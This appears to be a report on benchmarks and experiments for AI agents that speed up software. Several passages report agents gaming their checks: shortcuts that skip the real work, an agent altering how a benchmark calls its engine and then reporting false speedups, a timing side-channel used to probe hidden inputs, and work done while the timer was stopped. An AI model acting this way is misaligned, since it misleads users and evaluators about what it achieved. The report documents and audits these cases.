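Another language model labelled the optimisations in 476 of the final programs and found none in 115, almost a quarter. In 225, the agent had changed the computation, for example by using a better algorithm or storing a result instead of calculating it again. In 132, it had spread the work over several cores or used instructions that process several numbers at once. Only 40 contained changes to the compiler or build settings, which control how source code becomes a running program.

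Human programmers have similar habits. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares performance changes that agents and people proposed to open-source projects. In each group, 33% of the changes were improvements to memory use and 21% were better algorithms.

Many of the runs that failed to speed up a program had more basic problems. In 61 of the 480 runs, the researchers found no command that timed or profiled anything. Only seven of those runs (11%) produced a correct program at least 1.25× faster, compared with 45% of the runs that used a profiler. Much of this gap arises because some models measure more than others and some tasks are easier to measure, so profiling itself may have helped only a little.

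An agent can also optimise code that never runs. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote a matrix multiplication function in HPL, a program that solves equations. It then compared the old and new executables and found them identical. The build had linked the program to a different multiplication function, so the agent switched to that one. An agent that only reads the source code could easily miss that the first function was unused.

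### When build settings matter

The molecular simulator GROMACS is the clearest case of a program whose speed depends on its settings. In one run, the agent changed only the configuration, not the source code. Liu and colleagues ran the same code with four combinations of two settings: the number of threads (parts of a program that can run at the same time on different cores) and AVX2 (processor instructions that handle several numbers at once).

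| | One thread | Four threads |
|---|---|---|
| AVX2 off | 0.29× | 0.99× |
| AVX2 on | 0.71× | 2.12× |

All four versions gave correct results, and they ran at 0.29× to 2.12× the original's speed. The original already used four threads but had AVX2 off, so the available gain was about 2.1×, from turning AVX2 on, which is less than the full range suggests.

Most agents found the setting. In the main results for version 1.0, ten of the twelve agents more than doubled GROMACS's speed, and the other two saved no time. Seven of the ten cut the running time by 52% or 53%, almost exactly what the setting saves on its own.

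Build and thread settings rarely helped this much on other programs. The researchers tried a fixed recipe of standard settings wherever a task allowed. Only GROMACS became more than 1.25× faster, and the recipe's overall score was 3.85%. On eight tasks, combining the compiler's highest standard optimisation level with the processor's full instruction set changed the numerical output enough to fail the public test. The agents' neglect of build settings therefore looks mostly reasonable, but checking them takes little effort and would have doubled the speed of GROMACS for the two agents that gained nothing.

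Settings can also start to matter after an agent changes the code. One agent made the fluid simulator Palabos run in parallel. With the default thread count, the new version took 11 minutes, because the program detected all 192 processors on the host machine although the task allowed only four cores. With four threads, it took 1.5 seconds. An agent that timed only the default would probably have concluded that running the program in parallel was a mistake.

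### Two changes that work only together

The same problem arises between two changes to the code. QiboTN, a simulator of quantum circuits, loads large software libraries for tensors (multidimensional tables of numbers) each time it starts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made two important changes. It sent more circuits to a fast exact simulator that does not need these libraries, and it postponed loading the libraries until the program needed them.

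Liu and colleagues switched the changes on and off separately and timed the program on six small circuits:

| Version | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 77 s | 1× |
| Postponed loading only | 76 s | 1.01× |
| Fast simulator only | 51 s | 1.5× |
| Both changes | 8 s | 9.6× |

Once the fast simulator is in place, postponing the loading of the libraries makes the program 6.4× faster. The program no longer uses the libraries, so loading them at the start wastes about seven seconds per circuit. Without the fast simulator, the program still needs them, so postponing the loading only moves the delay.

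An agent that tests one change at a time could easily miss this gain. If it tried postponed loading first, it would see an improvement of about 1%. Repeated timings of the same program in this benchmark typically vary by about 3%, so the agent would have good reason to discard the change. To get the full gain, it would then have to find the fast simulator and remember to try postponed loading again.

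Most runs on version 1.0 missed the combination or failed to make it work. None of the twelve agents' reported QiboTN runs saved more than 34% of the running time, while this program saved almost 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reported run, the median of its three, saved 1%. GPT-6 Astra later achieved speedups of 7.9× to 11.5× in all three of its runs on version 1.1.

The gain is this large partly because the inputs are small. Each circuit takes little more than a second to process, not counting the seven seconds spent loading libraries, so loading accounts for most of the run time. In an hour-long simulation, the same seven seconds would be about 0.2% of the time.

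Testing every combination would solve the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional change. Ten possible changes give 1,024 combinations. At a minute per test, that takes 17 hours, more than twice the time limit. A faster method is to test each of the ten separately, keep the best one, then test each of the remaining nine on top of it, and so on. This takes at most 55 tests and would have found both QiboTN changes. It would miss a pair in which neither change helps alone.

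Compiler designers have struggled with this for decades, because a compiler also applies many optimisations that affect one another. *A Survey on Compiler Autotuning using Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes choosing which optimisations to apply from choosing their order, which is even harder. Ten optimisations can be applied in more than 3.6 million orders. *Equality Saturation* (2010) points out that a bad first choice can permanently block a later improvement. For example, replacing a multiplication by five with a faster shift and addition may hide the multiplication from a later step that could have done something better with it. The paper proposes keeping both the old and new versions so that later steps can work on either.

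Agents can do something similar by also keeping slower versions of a program, as AlphaEvolve does. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) tested this on 42 GPU programming tasks. A tree search, which can return to earlier versions and develop them in other directions, improved the results by 26% over always building on the best version so far.

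## Speeding up open-source libraries that experts have already improved

On Accelerate Bench, nobody knows how much faster a program could become. Other researchers have avoided this problem by taking an open-source library as it stood just before a human expert made it faster, asking an agent to speed it up, and comparing the agent's result with the expert's.

Python libraries such as NumPy, which does calculations on large arrays of numbers, and Pandas, which handles tables of data, suit this approach because their developers work in public. Anyone who wants to change the code proposes the edits in a pull request, which the maintainers review and then merge or reject. The set of edits is called a patch, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The website GitHub keeps the old and new versions of the code, so researchers can time both.

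### Turning an old improvement into a task

For *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 102,241 pull requests and kept 140 as tasks. They ran each library's unit tests before and after the change and looked for tests that became reliably faster. Those tests are both the workload and the correctness check, and the agent is told which functions to speed up.

Unit tests are poor workloads for measuring speed because developers keep them short. Those in SWE-Perf take 0.28 seconds on average. For *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a separate workload script for each of 498 tasks. This took nearly 200 hours, according to a blog post on the project, also titled *SWE-fficiency* (Ma and Reddi, 2026). The team also had a language model write scripts, but the expert's patch made no significant difference on 47% of them. The agent sees the workload but has to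 find the relevant unit tests itself.

GSO automates more of the process. A language model picks out likely performance improvements and writes tests for them, and Shetty and colleagues keep those where the expert's patch clearly helps. After a manual review, they had 102 tasks from ten projects. About 60% involve code in languages other than Python, such as C. They give the agent one test script and instruct it in their prompt not to over-optimise for that script's inputs. The final score depends on all the tests.

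### One patch under two scoring rules

One SWE-fficiency task is to speed up comparisons between columns of data in Pandas. The old code converted the results into separate Python objects, which is slow. The expert's patch kept them in a compact array, with a second array to mark missing values, and made the workload 20.5× faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a faster route for columns with no missing values, which made the workload only 2.3× faster.

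SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, so this patch scores 2.3/20.5, or about 0.11. GSO passes a patch only if it reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed, which here means a speedup of about 19.5×, so this patch fails, just as it would if it had broken Pandas.

The two benchmarks also combine tasks differently. Suppose the agent exactly matches the expert on nine other tasks. GSO's rule gives it 90%. SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of the ten ratios:

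10 / (9 + 20.5/2.3) ≈ 0.56

If the Pandas patch had failed a test, SWE-fficiency would have counted it as no speedup, with a ratio of 1/20.5. The overall score would then fall to 0.34, while GSO's would stay at 90%. GSO's score therefore measures how often an agent can stand in for the expert. The SWE-fficiency score gives partial credit, but one bad result can pull the whole score down.

SWE-Perf reports the share of running time saved, with a deduction for noise, rather than the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. The scoring program lowers the old version's timings by 1%, then 2% and so on, and records the largest reduction at which the new version is still significantly faster. On the Pandas task, the agent could score at most 57% and the expert at most 95%.

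### From under 5% to 44%

The first results were poor. In May 2025, Claude 4.0 scored highest on GSO, at under 5%, and GPT-4o solved none of the tasks. On SWE-Perf, the best combination was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the open-source harness OpenHands, which cut running time by 2.26%, compared with 10.85% for the experts. The 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested on SWE-fficiency scored between 0.024 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 0.225 (Claude Opus 4.5).

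GSO scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's o3 led in the summer of 2025 with about 12%. Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to a winter update from GSO (2025). In the official results available from Shetty and colleagues by July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.1%, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% at a high effort setting, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.2%. All three are older than the models at the top of the Accelerate Bench table, so the current best score is probably higher.

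The other two benchmarks have fewer recent results. On SWE-fficiency, LLM Stats lists 0.348 for MiniMax M3, from June 2026, and on SWE-Perf it lists 3.1% for MiniMax M2.1.

Some of the passes on GSO may be shortcuts, changes that raise the score without doing the intended work. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare each agent's patch with the expert's patch and the tests several times, then took a majority vote. It classed 30% of the attempts as shortcuts, such as storing results between calls or deleting features. In 18% of all attempts, the agent took a shortcut and still passed the correctness tests, but many of these were too slow to meet the 95% threshold and so did not count as successes. The GSO leaderboard now has a second column that penalises detected shortcuts, but the scores above do not include that penalty.

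### Why a score of 0.15 can mean parity with the expert

GPT-5.2's patches beat the expert's on 52% of SWE-fficiency tasks, although its overall score was 0.148. In a July 2026 study of how reliable these benchmarks are, Chen and colleagues calculated that the median ratio of its speedup to the expert's was 1.004, so its typical patch was about as fast as the expert's. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 typically achieved 15% of an expert's speedup.

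The harmonic mean explains the difference. A failed patch counts as no speedup, so if the expert made the workload 1,000 times faster, the agent's ratio is 0.001, the lowest the benchmark allows. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and failed that one would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Under GSO's rule, it would score 99.8%.

Real scores have the same problem. For eight models that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten of the 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the score. A single task accounted for a third of the weight for Opus 4.5, whose score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34 without it.

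A severe penalty for broken code may be reasonable, but the size of this one depends on the expert's speedup, not on how badly the agent's patch failed. GSO also uses a harmonic mean, but only across the tests within a task, so a disastrous result on one test can make the agent fail that task without affecting its results on others.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the SWE-fficiency scores with a minimum ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.001, so that a failure counts against a model by at most one unit more than matching the expert does. The table shows each model's score and rank.

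| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, minimum 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) |
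| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings put 9 of the 28 pairs of models in a different order. GPT-5, for example, is seventh in one and second in the other. Applying the new minimum changes six of the eight SWE-fficiency ranks and makes the top four match GSO's.

In all three columns, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 rank ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is last. The order among the first three models depends on the scoring rule, and GPT-5 could rank almost anywhere.

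The scoring rule explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks' rankings. When Chen and colleagues applied a GSO-style pass mark to the SWE-fficiency results, the benchmarks still ranked six pairs of models differently. They contain different tasks, so a model can be better at one set than the other.

### Experts' patches that stop being faster

A score relative to an expert is only as reliable as the measurement of the expert's speedup. The SWE-Perf replays on four types of cloud machine were part of a larger test of that measurement. Chen and colleagues ran all 740 expert patches from the three benchmarks three times on each type of machine. They checked whether each patch made the code faster in all 12 runs, and whether it also met its benchmark's original standard for inclusion.

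| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 runs | Met the original standard in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

GSO's figure in the last column is low partly because its standard is strict. A task fails if the speedup is below 1.2× on even one selected test on one machine (1.1× for some tasks with few tests). In 52 of the 63 tasks that failed, the expert's patch was still faster every time.

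SWE-Perf does worst because the typical expert patch there yields almost no speedup. The experts' 10.85% gain is an average, which a minority of large gains can raise. SWE-Perf's timings were steadier than those of GSO and SWE-fficiency, but the typical expert patch cuts running time by 54% on GSO and 56% on SWE-fficiency, so a few points of noise rarely matter on those two. Small differences between agents on SWE-Perf therefore mean very little.

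### Tasks that some agent has already solved

Chen and colleagues also asked how many tasks are still hard. They checked ten public submissions, each using a different model in OpenHands, on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert patches had passed every check. At least one submission matched or beat the expert patch on 384 tasks, and at least one beat the original code on 449.

This measure is generous because it takes the best of ten attempts on each task. No single model came close to 384. But a user with a good workload and reliable tests could also run several agents and keep the fastest correct patch, so the figure is achievable at a higher cost.

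On the other 66 tasks, the best patch usually came close to the expert's speed, with a median of 85.3% on GSO and 87.9% on SWE-fficiency. Nearly all of these patches receive no credit under GSO's pass mark.

### Wrong functions, small fixes and avoided C code

Earlier agents often fell much further short, and the benchmark teams describe three recurrent reasons.

Agents often worked on the wrong function. In Ma and colleagues' analysis, over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agent never edited, even though it edited the same file as the expert more than half of the time. In one Pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sped up a function deep in the chain of calls, while the expert changed one nearer the top. If one function calls another a million times, making the inner function 20% faster saves at most 20% of the running time, but rewriting the outer one to make a single call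 could save nearly all of it.

Knowing where to change the code isn't enough, however. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a description of the expert's strategy, including which files to change, it still solved only 5.7% of GSO's tasks on the first attempt.

Agents also tended to make small, local fixes, such as storing a result for reuse or adding a fast path for one kind of input, and then stop. On SWE-fficiency, runs that fell short of the expert typically ended after 30 to 50 actions, although the limit was 100. On GSO, Shetty and colleagues found that 75% of runs ended before 100 steps, although at least 200 were allowed. Starting over helped more than raising the step limit. For o4-mini, eight attempts of up to 50 steps each solved 8.8% of the tasks, while one attempt of up to 400 steps solved 2.0%.

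At worst, a local fix changed what the library does. Pandas has a function that applies a calculation to groups of rows, and one agent made it return its input unchanged. The workload ran faster, but anyone who used the function for its real purpose would get wrong results.

The third weakness was low-level code. NumPy and Pandas are fast because much of their work happens in C or similar languages, which let programmers control memory directly. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of GSO's Python-only tasks and 4.0% of the rest. When asked to speed up a NumPy operation written in C, it left the C code unchanged and added a Python replacement on top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried low-level instructions on an image-processing task, but its program read memory incorrectly and crashed.

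Agents' avoidance of low-level code seems to have declined the most by 2026. Opus 4.7 solved 45 GSO tasks (44.1%), but only 42 tasks in the benchmark are Python-only, so at least three of the tasks it solved, and probably many more, were not. Agents in Accelerate Bench also sped up large C++ programs.

Agents still fall short of the expert's speed, but now often by 10 or 15%, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Pandas patch fell almost 90% short. Of the best patches for the 66 unsolved tasks, 32 used the same broad kind of optimisation as the expert, such as a better algorithm, but gained less speed from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often find a useful idea but don't apply it widely or carefully enough.

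The 68% figure comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it may not reflect how often newer agents choose the wrong function. GSO's winter update reports that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro explored more before making a change and patched symptoms less often, which should help.

### Hundreds of workloads at once

GSO and SWE-fficiency test the part of the library that the expert improved. A maintainer also has to avoid slowing the library down for its other users. *FormulaCode* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this concern with 957 tasks from 70 scientific Python libraries. Each task includes an average of 264.6 performance workloads that the libraries' developers had already written to catch slowdowns. The agent can see and run all of them.

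A change that speeds up one workload can slow another. Suppose finding a row in a table takes 1 millisecond. An agent adds an index, which takes 50 milliseconds to build on first use and cuts each search to 0.01 milliseconds. A workload with 1,000 searches drops from 1,000 milliseconds to 60, almost 17× faster, but a workload with one search goes from 1 millisecond to about 50. The index saves time only for workloads with at least 51 searches, and a benchmark with just the first workload would not show the slowdown.

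The index also takes up memory. Some of FormulaCode's workloads measure memory use, but GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency measure only running time, according to *SWE-Opt* (2026). An agent could double a library's memory use without lowering its score on those three.

FormulaCode takes the geometric mean of the speedups over all workloads. The index would get about 0.58× on the two workloads above, a slowdown. The benchmark then subtracts the expert's speedup from the agent's and calls the difference the advantage, which is zero when the agent matches the expert.

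Sehgal and colleagues tested seven combinations of four 2025 models and two harnesses on 108 of the tasks. Every combination made the libraries faster overall but had a negative advantage. The experts' average speedup was only 1.10×, probably because most of the workloads barely use the code that the expert changed.

The two measures can disagree. In the Terminus 2 harness, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved a 1.099× speedup, almost the same as the experts, but its advantage was −0.041. In OpenHands, its speedup was only 1.054×, but its advantage was the best, at −0.011. Sehgal and colleagues explain that large gains on a few easy tasks can raise the overall speedup, but experts usually gain a lot on those tasks too.

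FormulaCode reports a similar result within libraries, from a demonstration on a small subset of the data. Sonnet 4 led the experts by 0.075 when each workload counted separately, but the lead disappeared when the researchers grouped workloads by the part of the library they test. Sonnet 4 had made large improvements in a few places, while the experts' gains were spread more evenly.

### What an expert's patch adds and what it costs

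An expert's patch makes an agent's low score easier to interpret. When an agent gets a 2.3× speedup on a task where a person got 20.5×, a much larger gain was clearly possible. No agent sped up NEMO on Accelerate Bench, but without an expert's patch for comparison, the reason could have been either the agents or the program.

GPT-5.2 beat the expert's result on half of SWE-fficiency's tasks, so that result is not an upper limit. GSO gives no extra credit for beating the expert. As agents improve, more tasks will need a stronger reference than a patch that a volunteer wrote years ago.

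Using past patches also makes the tasks unlike ordinary performance work. In each task, somebody has already found an improvement, and the workload runs the code they changed. An engineer with a slow program can't be sure that an improvement exists or that the workload runs the code that needs changing. An agent that found a larger improvement elsewhere in the library would get no credit for it, because the workload would not run that code.

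The expert's solution can also become the standard for good work. In a Pandas task about converting a column to a dictionary, the expert achieved a 1.38× speedup and GPT-5 mini achieved 1.98× with a different method. Ma and colleagues cite GPT-5 mini's patch as an example of edits that are harder to maintain. They may be right, but the speedup score doesn't measure maintainability, and a maintainer might prefer the faster version. Of the 66 best patches that fell short of the expert, 11 used a different kind of optimisation and still reached at least 90% of the expert's speed.

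Memorisation is harder to rule out. The experts' patches are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A model that reproduced them from memory would pass the GSO tasks, and on FormulaCode its advantage over the experts would be zero, which is higher than any of the seven agents scored.

There is some evidence that agents have not copied much from expert solutions in their training data. GSO's solutions were already public when Claude 4.0 scored under 5%, so exposure alone evidently didn't help it much. Sehgal and colleagues looked for an effect of training on the experts' solutions and found very little. They also add new tasks every month so that some are newer than the models' training data. However, they tested only models from 2025, and newer models may have memorized more. Copying also can't fully explain any case where an agent clearly beats the expert.

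## A regular-expression engine that fitted its benchmark too closely

An agent's program can beat an expert's on a public benchmark and still be slower in ordinary use, even if the agent copied nothing. In August 2026, the programmer Dan Luu described a deliberate test of this in *The benchmarkpocalypse*. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol worked on a regular-expression engine for a month with almost no supervision.

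A regular expression is a pattern that describes text, such as `colou?r`, which matches both "color" and "colour". Search tools and text editors use a regular-expression engine to find the matches. The agent's target was rebar, a public benchmark suite for such engines. The engine to beat was the Rust programming language's regex library, which Luu considers the fastest general-purpose engine. Luu told the agent not to overfit, meaning not to tune the engine to the benchmark at the expense of other uses.

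After about two weeks, the agent's engine roughly matched Rust's. Two weeks later, the agent reported a geometric mean speedup of 1.4× over Rust's engine across all of rebar.

Luu then ran the engine on a held-out set of benchmarks for ripgrep, a tool that searches files for text. Where the engine finished, it took ten times as long as Rust's. In some cases it was too slow to be worth waiting for.

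Next, Luu told the agent that there was a held-out benchmark and that it would count when the agent's work was judged. The agent made its optimisations more general, and the engine then took 2.4 times as long as Rust's on the held-out set. A coding agent had written these benchmarks too, and some made little sense. On those that seemed to matter, the engine took four times as long as Rust's.

Luu concludes that such a warning works better than an instruction not to overfit, but has not tried it on enough cases to know whether that holds in general. The agent also had extra working time after the warning, and no comparison run gave it the same extra time without the warning.

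The 1.4× figure turned out to be wrong as well. The agent had changed the way rebar calls the engine, which allowed optimisations that the official benchmark doesn't. Luu corrected this and let the agent continue, and the same thing happened again:

| Result on rebar | Agent's figure | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | 1.4× faster than Rust | 1.5× slower |
| After a few more hours | 1.28× faster | 1.4× slower |
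| After another night | 1.5× faster | not corrected |

The correction makes the overfitting look milder. The engine originally seemed 1.4× faster than Rust's on rebar and 2.4× slower on the held-out set, a gap of about 3.4×. The corrected rebar figure is 1.5× slower, which reduces the gap to 1.6×. Luu took these measurements quickly and warned that they are more likely than usual to contain mistakes.

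### Overfitting and shortcuts

The engine had two separate faults, overfitting and a shortcut. An overfitted program does the required work but is faster only on the measured inputs, while a shortcut raises the score without doing the work. For example, an overfitted engine might have a fast routine for patterns that begin with a capital letter, because many benchmark patterns do. It would still find the right matches for every other pattern, but more slowly.

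Luu found the shortcuts after looking for a minute. One benchmark counts the matches of `(?s)^(.*)$` in a text. The agent's engine returned the count without reading the text. In another case, the benchmark required a separate search of each line, but the engine searched many lines at once.

The first shortcut applies to a pattern that matches the entire text, whatever it contains. The count is therefore always one, so the engine's answer was correct, and getting it instantly would be useful to someone who needed that count. But the benchmark is meant to measure how fast an engine gets through a text, and the result was worthless for that purpose.

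Testing on new inputs exposes overfitting, because the program stays correct but runs slower. It would not expose the counting shortcut, which is correct and fast on any text, or Mythos Preview's trick of doing the computation while the timer was stopped. To catch these, somebody has to read the code or check what the timer covers. Reading the code is less helpful for detecting overfitting, because each specialised routine can look like ordinary good engineering.

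### Seven per cent on real searches

The engine was still good at some things. One of its modes translates a pattern into machine code, which can take several seconds but often makes a long search faster. Luu's second post, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, describes having an agent add this mode to ripgrep. The modified ripgrep starts searching with its normal engine while another thread compiles the pattern, then switches to the compiled version.

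A few very simple queries ran 2× to 4× faster, but the gain was only about 7% on representative held-out queries where the compiled mode should be on. The held-out queries came from Luu's own history with Codex, and most looked nothing like `colou?r`. Half of the patterns were at least 55 characters long, and many of the longest were lists of function names. On complex patterns, Rust's engine often has a clever algorithm where the agent's compiler falls back on a naive one.

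The original target had a number to improve, a fixed set of inputs, a strong engine for comparison and a definite right answer for every search, but nobody had established that the inputs resembled real searches or how much each should count. Rebar's documentation calls the suite a "biased barometer" of speed. Luu, who admitted to knowing almost nothing about how people use regular expressions, took the geometric mean, which gives every benchmark equal weight.

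A benchmark that weights all patterns equally can show a speedup for an engine that is slower in actual use. Suppose a suite has nine simple patterns and one long list of names, and a new engine is twice as fast on the simple patterns and five times slower on the list. The geometric mean is a 1.6× speedup. But if a user's old engine spends 60% of its time on such lists and the rest on simple patterns, the new one takes 0.4/2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.2 times as long overall. The agent can't correct for this because the task doesn't include the 60% figure.

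Luu also tried the opposite approach and had an agent tune the engine, without the compiled mode, to some of these Codex queries. After one round of work, the tuned engine was 2% faster than standard ripgrep on later queries, a gain small enough to be timing noise. But the engine had previously been well behind Rust's on held-out tests, and new queries for tuning and testing arrive every day.

### Hidden tests and audits

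Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent both faults. PERFOPT-Bench, from July 2026, uses hidden tests and has experts review speedups that an automated screen flags as suspicious. Cui and colleagues count a gain only if the same method would stay fast on an equivalent workload.

Cui and colleagues list seven shortcuts among the results of seven agents on twelve tasks. The largest recorded speedup was 492.8×. In one typical case, the agent studied how the test code exercised the program, then rewrote the program to suit those tests without changing the test code. Cui and colleagues discarded one of the seven shortcut results and repeated the other six under stricter instructions, which gave valid speedups between 1.0× and 13.1×.

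Two of the six came from the same task, a program that solves sparse systems of equations. GPT-5.5 in Codex and Kimi K2.6 in the OpenCode harness had both found a way to produce the expected answers without computing them. Under the stricter instructions, GPT-5.5 made the program 13.1× faster by legitimate means, while Kimi K2.6 achieved only 0.99×, so all of its earlier gain had come from the shortcut. The first score therefore doesn't help to tell whether an agent that takes a shortcut can also do the real work.

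Only one expert reviewed the audit's suspicious cases, and nobody examined the rest as closely. Many valid speedups on these tasks were around 10×, so a shortcut that produced an 8× speedup would have looked plausible and might have gone unnoticed.

### Fresh inputs from secret seeds

HPCAgent-Bench, from October 2026, relies more on automatic checks. A program can generate random inputs from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same inputs. Budanaz and colleagues use two secret seeds:

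1. While working, the agent can send a program to a scoring tool, which tests it on inputs from the first seed. The tool reports a speedup but never shows the inputs or the program's output.
2. For the final grade, the benchmark generates different inputs from the second seed. It checks the answers on these inputs and times the program on several of them, which differ in size.

One agent tried to discover the hidden input size and another hidden value that determined the best way to organise the computation. It submitted code that read these values and paused for a time that depended on them, so that the reported speedup would reveal them. If a program pauses for one second per unit, for example, a seven-second delay means the value is seven. The trick didn't help, because the final inputs came from the other seed. The agent's final program was about as fast as the original.

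Other checks target shortcuts that testing on new inputs would not expose. The benchmark flags code that pauses, reads the clock, opens files or loads other code while running. It also flags programs that run faster than the hardware should allow. The test machine's memory can supply at most 5.3 terabytes a second, so a program that has to read 53 gigabytes needs about 10 milliseconds, and the benchmark treats a time under 5 milliseconds as suspect. On a large enough text, the same rule would catch a regular-expression engine that counts matches without reading the text.

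The checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, about 0.5%, for people to inspect. This is not the rate of cheating, because some flagged programs may have been harmless and the checks can miss tricks nobody anticipated.

Hidden inputs also need a good generator to expose faults. In the list-search task described earlier, no number of new inputs from the practice generator would have revealed the fault in the programs that searched one region first. Budanaz and colleagues found cruder gaps in older test suites while adapting tasks from them. In 18 tasks, a program could pass while ignoring its input.

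A program can also fit one machine too closely. Budanaz and colleagues reran the agents' programs for short loops on a second type of machine. They skipped 29% of the C programs because they used features specific to the first machine. Of the remaining C programs, 99% were still correct. The ones with the largest speedups on one machine mostly had the largest on the other.

### What feedback is worth

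An agent can fit its program to a score it sees, so one possible defence is to withhold the score. Budanaz and colleagues tested this with three open-weight models by comparing agents that had the scoring tool with agents that did not. Both groups could submit only one final program.

| Effect of removing the scoring tool | Short loops | Scientific kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the final programs | 0.86× | 0.81× |
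| Cost of the model's tokens | 30% lower | 44% lower |
| Tasks solved | 5.6 points fewer | 8.3 points fewer (uncertain) |

Feedback therefore made the final programs faster on inputs that the scoring tool had never used, so the gain was not just a better fit to the scored inputs. Letting agents submit several final programs gave no further speedup. For a program that will run many times, it makes sense to keep the feedback and reserve separate inputs for the final judgement. Withholding the scores saves money but results in slower programs and probably fewer that work.

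### Faster minimum cuts, with the answers unchanged

Strict checks have also accompanied some large gains. A minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Finding one helps in judging, for example, how easily a computer network could break apart. The program VieCut finds minimum cuts exactly, and its developers had tuned it by hand for years. In *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*, Bader, Chhabra and colleagues (2026) set Claude Opus 5 to work on it.

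For each experiment, the agent had to predict the effect of one change and explain why it expected it. It then made the change and ran a fixed benchmark of 53 networks. It could keep the change only if

- the geometric mean of the running times fell
- all 53 runs finished
- every minimum cut had the same value as before.

The agent could not change the benchmark, the measurements or the input data. It kept 23 of 44 edits, and a person read all 23 and checked them for correctness. Using the model cost about $350.

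This check is stricter than most in performance work, because a network has only one minimum cut value and rounding doesn't come into it.

With 32 threads, the new version was 21.49× faster on the 49 networks that both versions could solve. The original failed on the other four, even with a tebibyte of memory and two hours for each. But the average combines two very different groups:

| Networks | One thread | 32 threads |
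|---|---|---|
| 20 from real websites and social networks | 1.28× | 1.63× |
| 33 artificial | 6.26× | 127× |

VieCut works in rounds, merging points of the network that a minimum cut can't separate. On most networks, each round merges a large share of the points. If each round halves the number of points, a network of 10,000 points needs about 13 rounds. Most of the artificial networks are built so that each round merges only one pair, and a network of the same size needs almost 10,000 rounds. An unnecessary hundredth of a second per round adds about 100 seconds there, instead of 0.13.

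The agent found several such inefficiencies. One was in VieCut, which kept its points in a queue with a separate compartment for every possible priority. That was fine for the real networks its developers had used, because their cuts were small. On an artificial network with 8,000 points and a minimum cut of 160 million, the queue used about 200 gibibytes, and VieCut rebuilt it in every round. The agent switched to a different kind of queue for such cases, and the running time fell from 215 seconds to 3.5.

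The 21.49× figure applies only to this mixture of networks. If real networks made up 90% of the benchmark, the same group averages would give about 2.5×. The agent also chose some settings to suit the 53 networks, such as switching methods at 10,000 points, and Bader and colleagues had not tested the result on other networks. They argue that the risk of overfitting is limited because the largest gains came from removing work that grows with the size of the network or its cut. Their argument is convincing for the queue but less so for the exact thresholds.

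The work has since reached users. In November 2026 Heidelberg University, where several of the researchers work, announced a new version of VieCut that is 8.9× faster with identical results. KaHIP's kaffpa, a related program that divides networks into parts, became 3.9× faster with unchanged quality. Both figures come from the developers, and the announcement does not break them down by type of network.

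### Guardrails in a prompt

A single programmer can apply similar rules in a prompt. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) describes months of such experiments. One of the first was to write a new version of UMAP, an algorithm that reduces data with hundreds of columns to just a few columns. Woolf first told Claude Opus 4.5 to keep working until the library was as fast as possible. The model adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped.

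The next prompt had a target and several guardrails:

- Measure the unchanged code first, and compare every later version with that baseline.
- Make all the benchmarks at least 1.2× faster.
- Change only the library, and never manipulate the benchmarks.
- Use no "unsafe" code, which gives up some of Rust's protection against memory errors.
- Continue until the results stop improving and there are no ideas left.

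The benchmarks covered several input sizes, up to 100,000 rows of 768 numbers, because a change that helps with small data may not help with large data. This time the model reached 1.2× and continued. The ban on manipulating benchmarks is similar to Luu's instruction not to overfit, and an agent could ignore it in the same way. The other rules are easier to enforce because a script can check whether every benchmark reached 1.2× and whether the code contains an unsafe block.

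Requiring every benchmark to improve is also stricter than requiring a better average. One change to VieCut made it about 5% slower on some dense networks, and the agent kept it because the average improved. Woolf's rule would have blocked that change, as well as any change that made the code much faster on one input but slightly slower on another.

UMAP's results are approximate, so the agent also needs a tolerance. Woolf posted another version of the prompt on Hacker News, under the username minimaxir, that allowed accuracy and similar measures to worsen by up to 5%. That loss also needs to be measured against a fixed baseline, because an agent that could lose 5% in each of ten rounds would end up with about 60% of the original accuracy.

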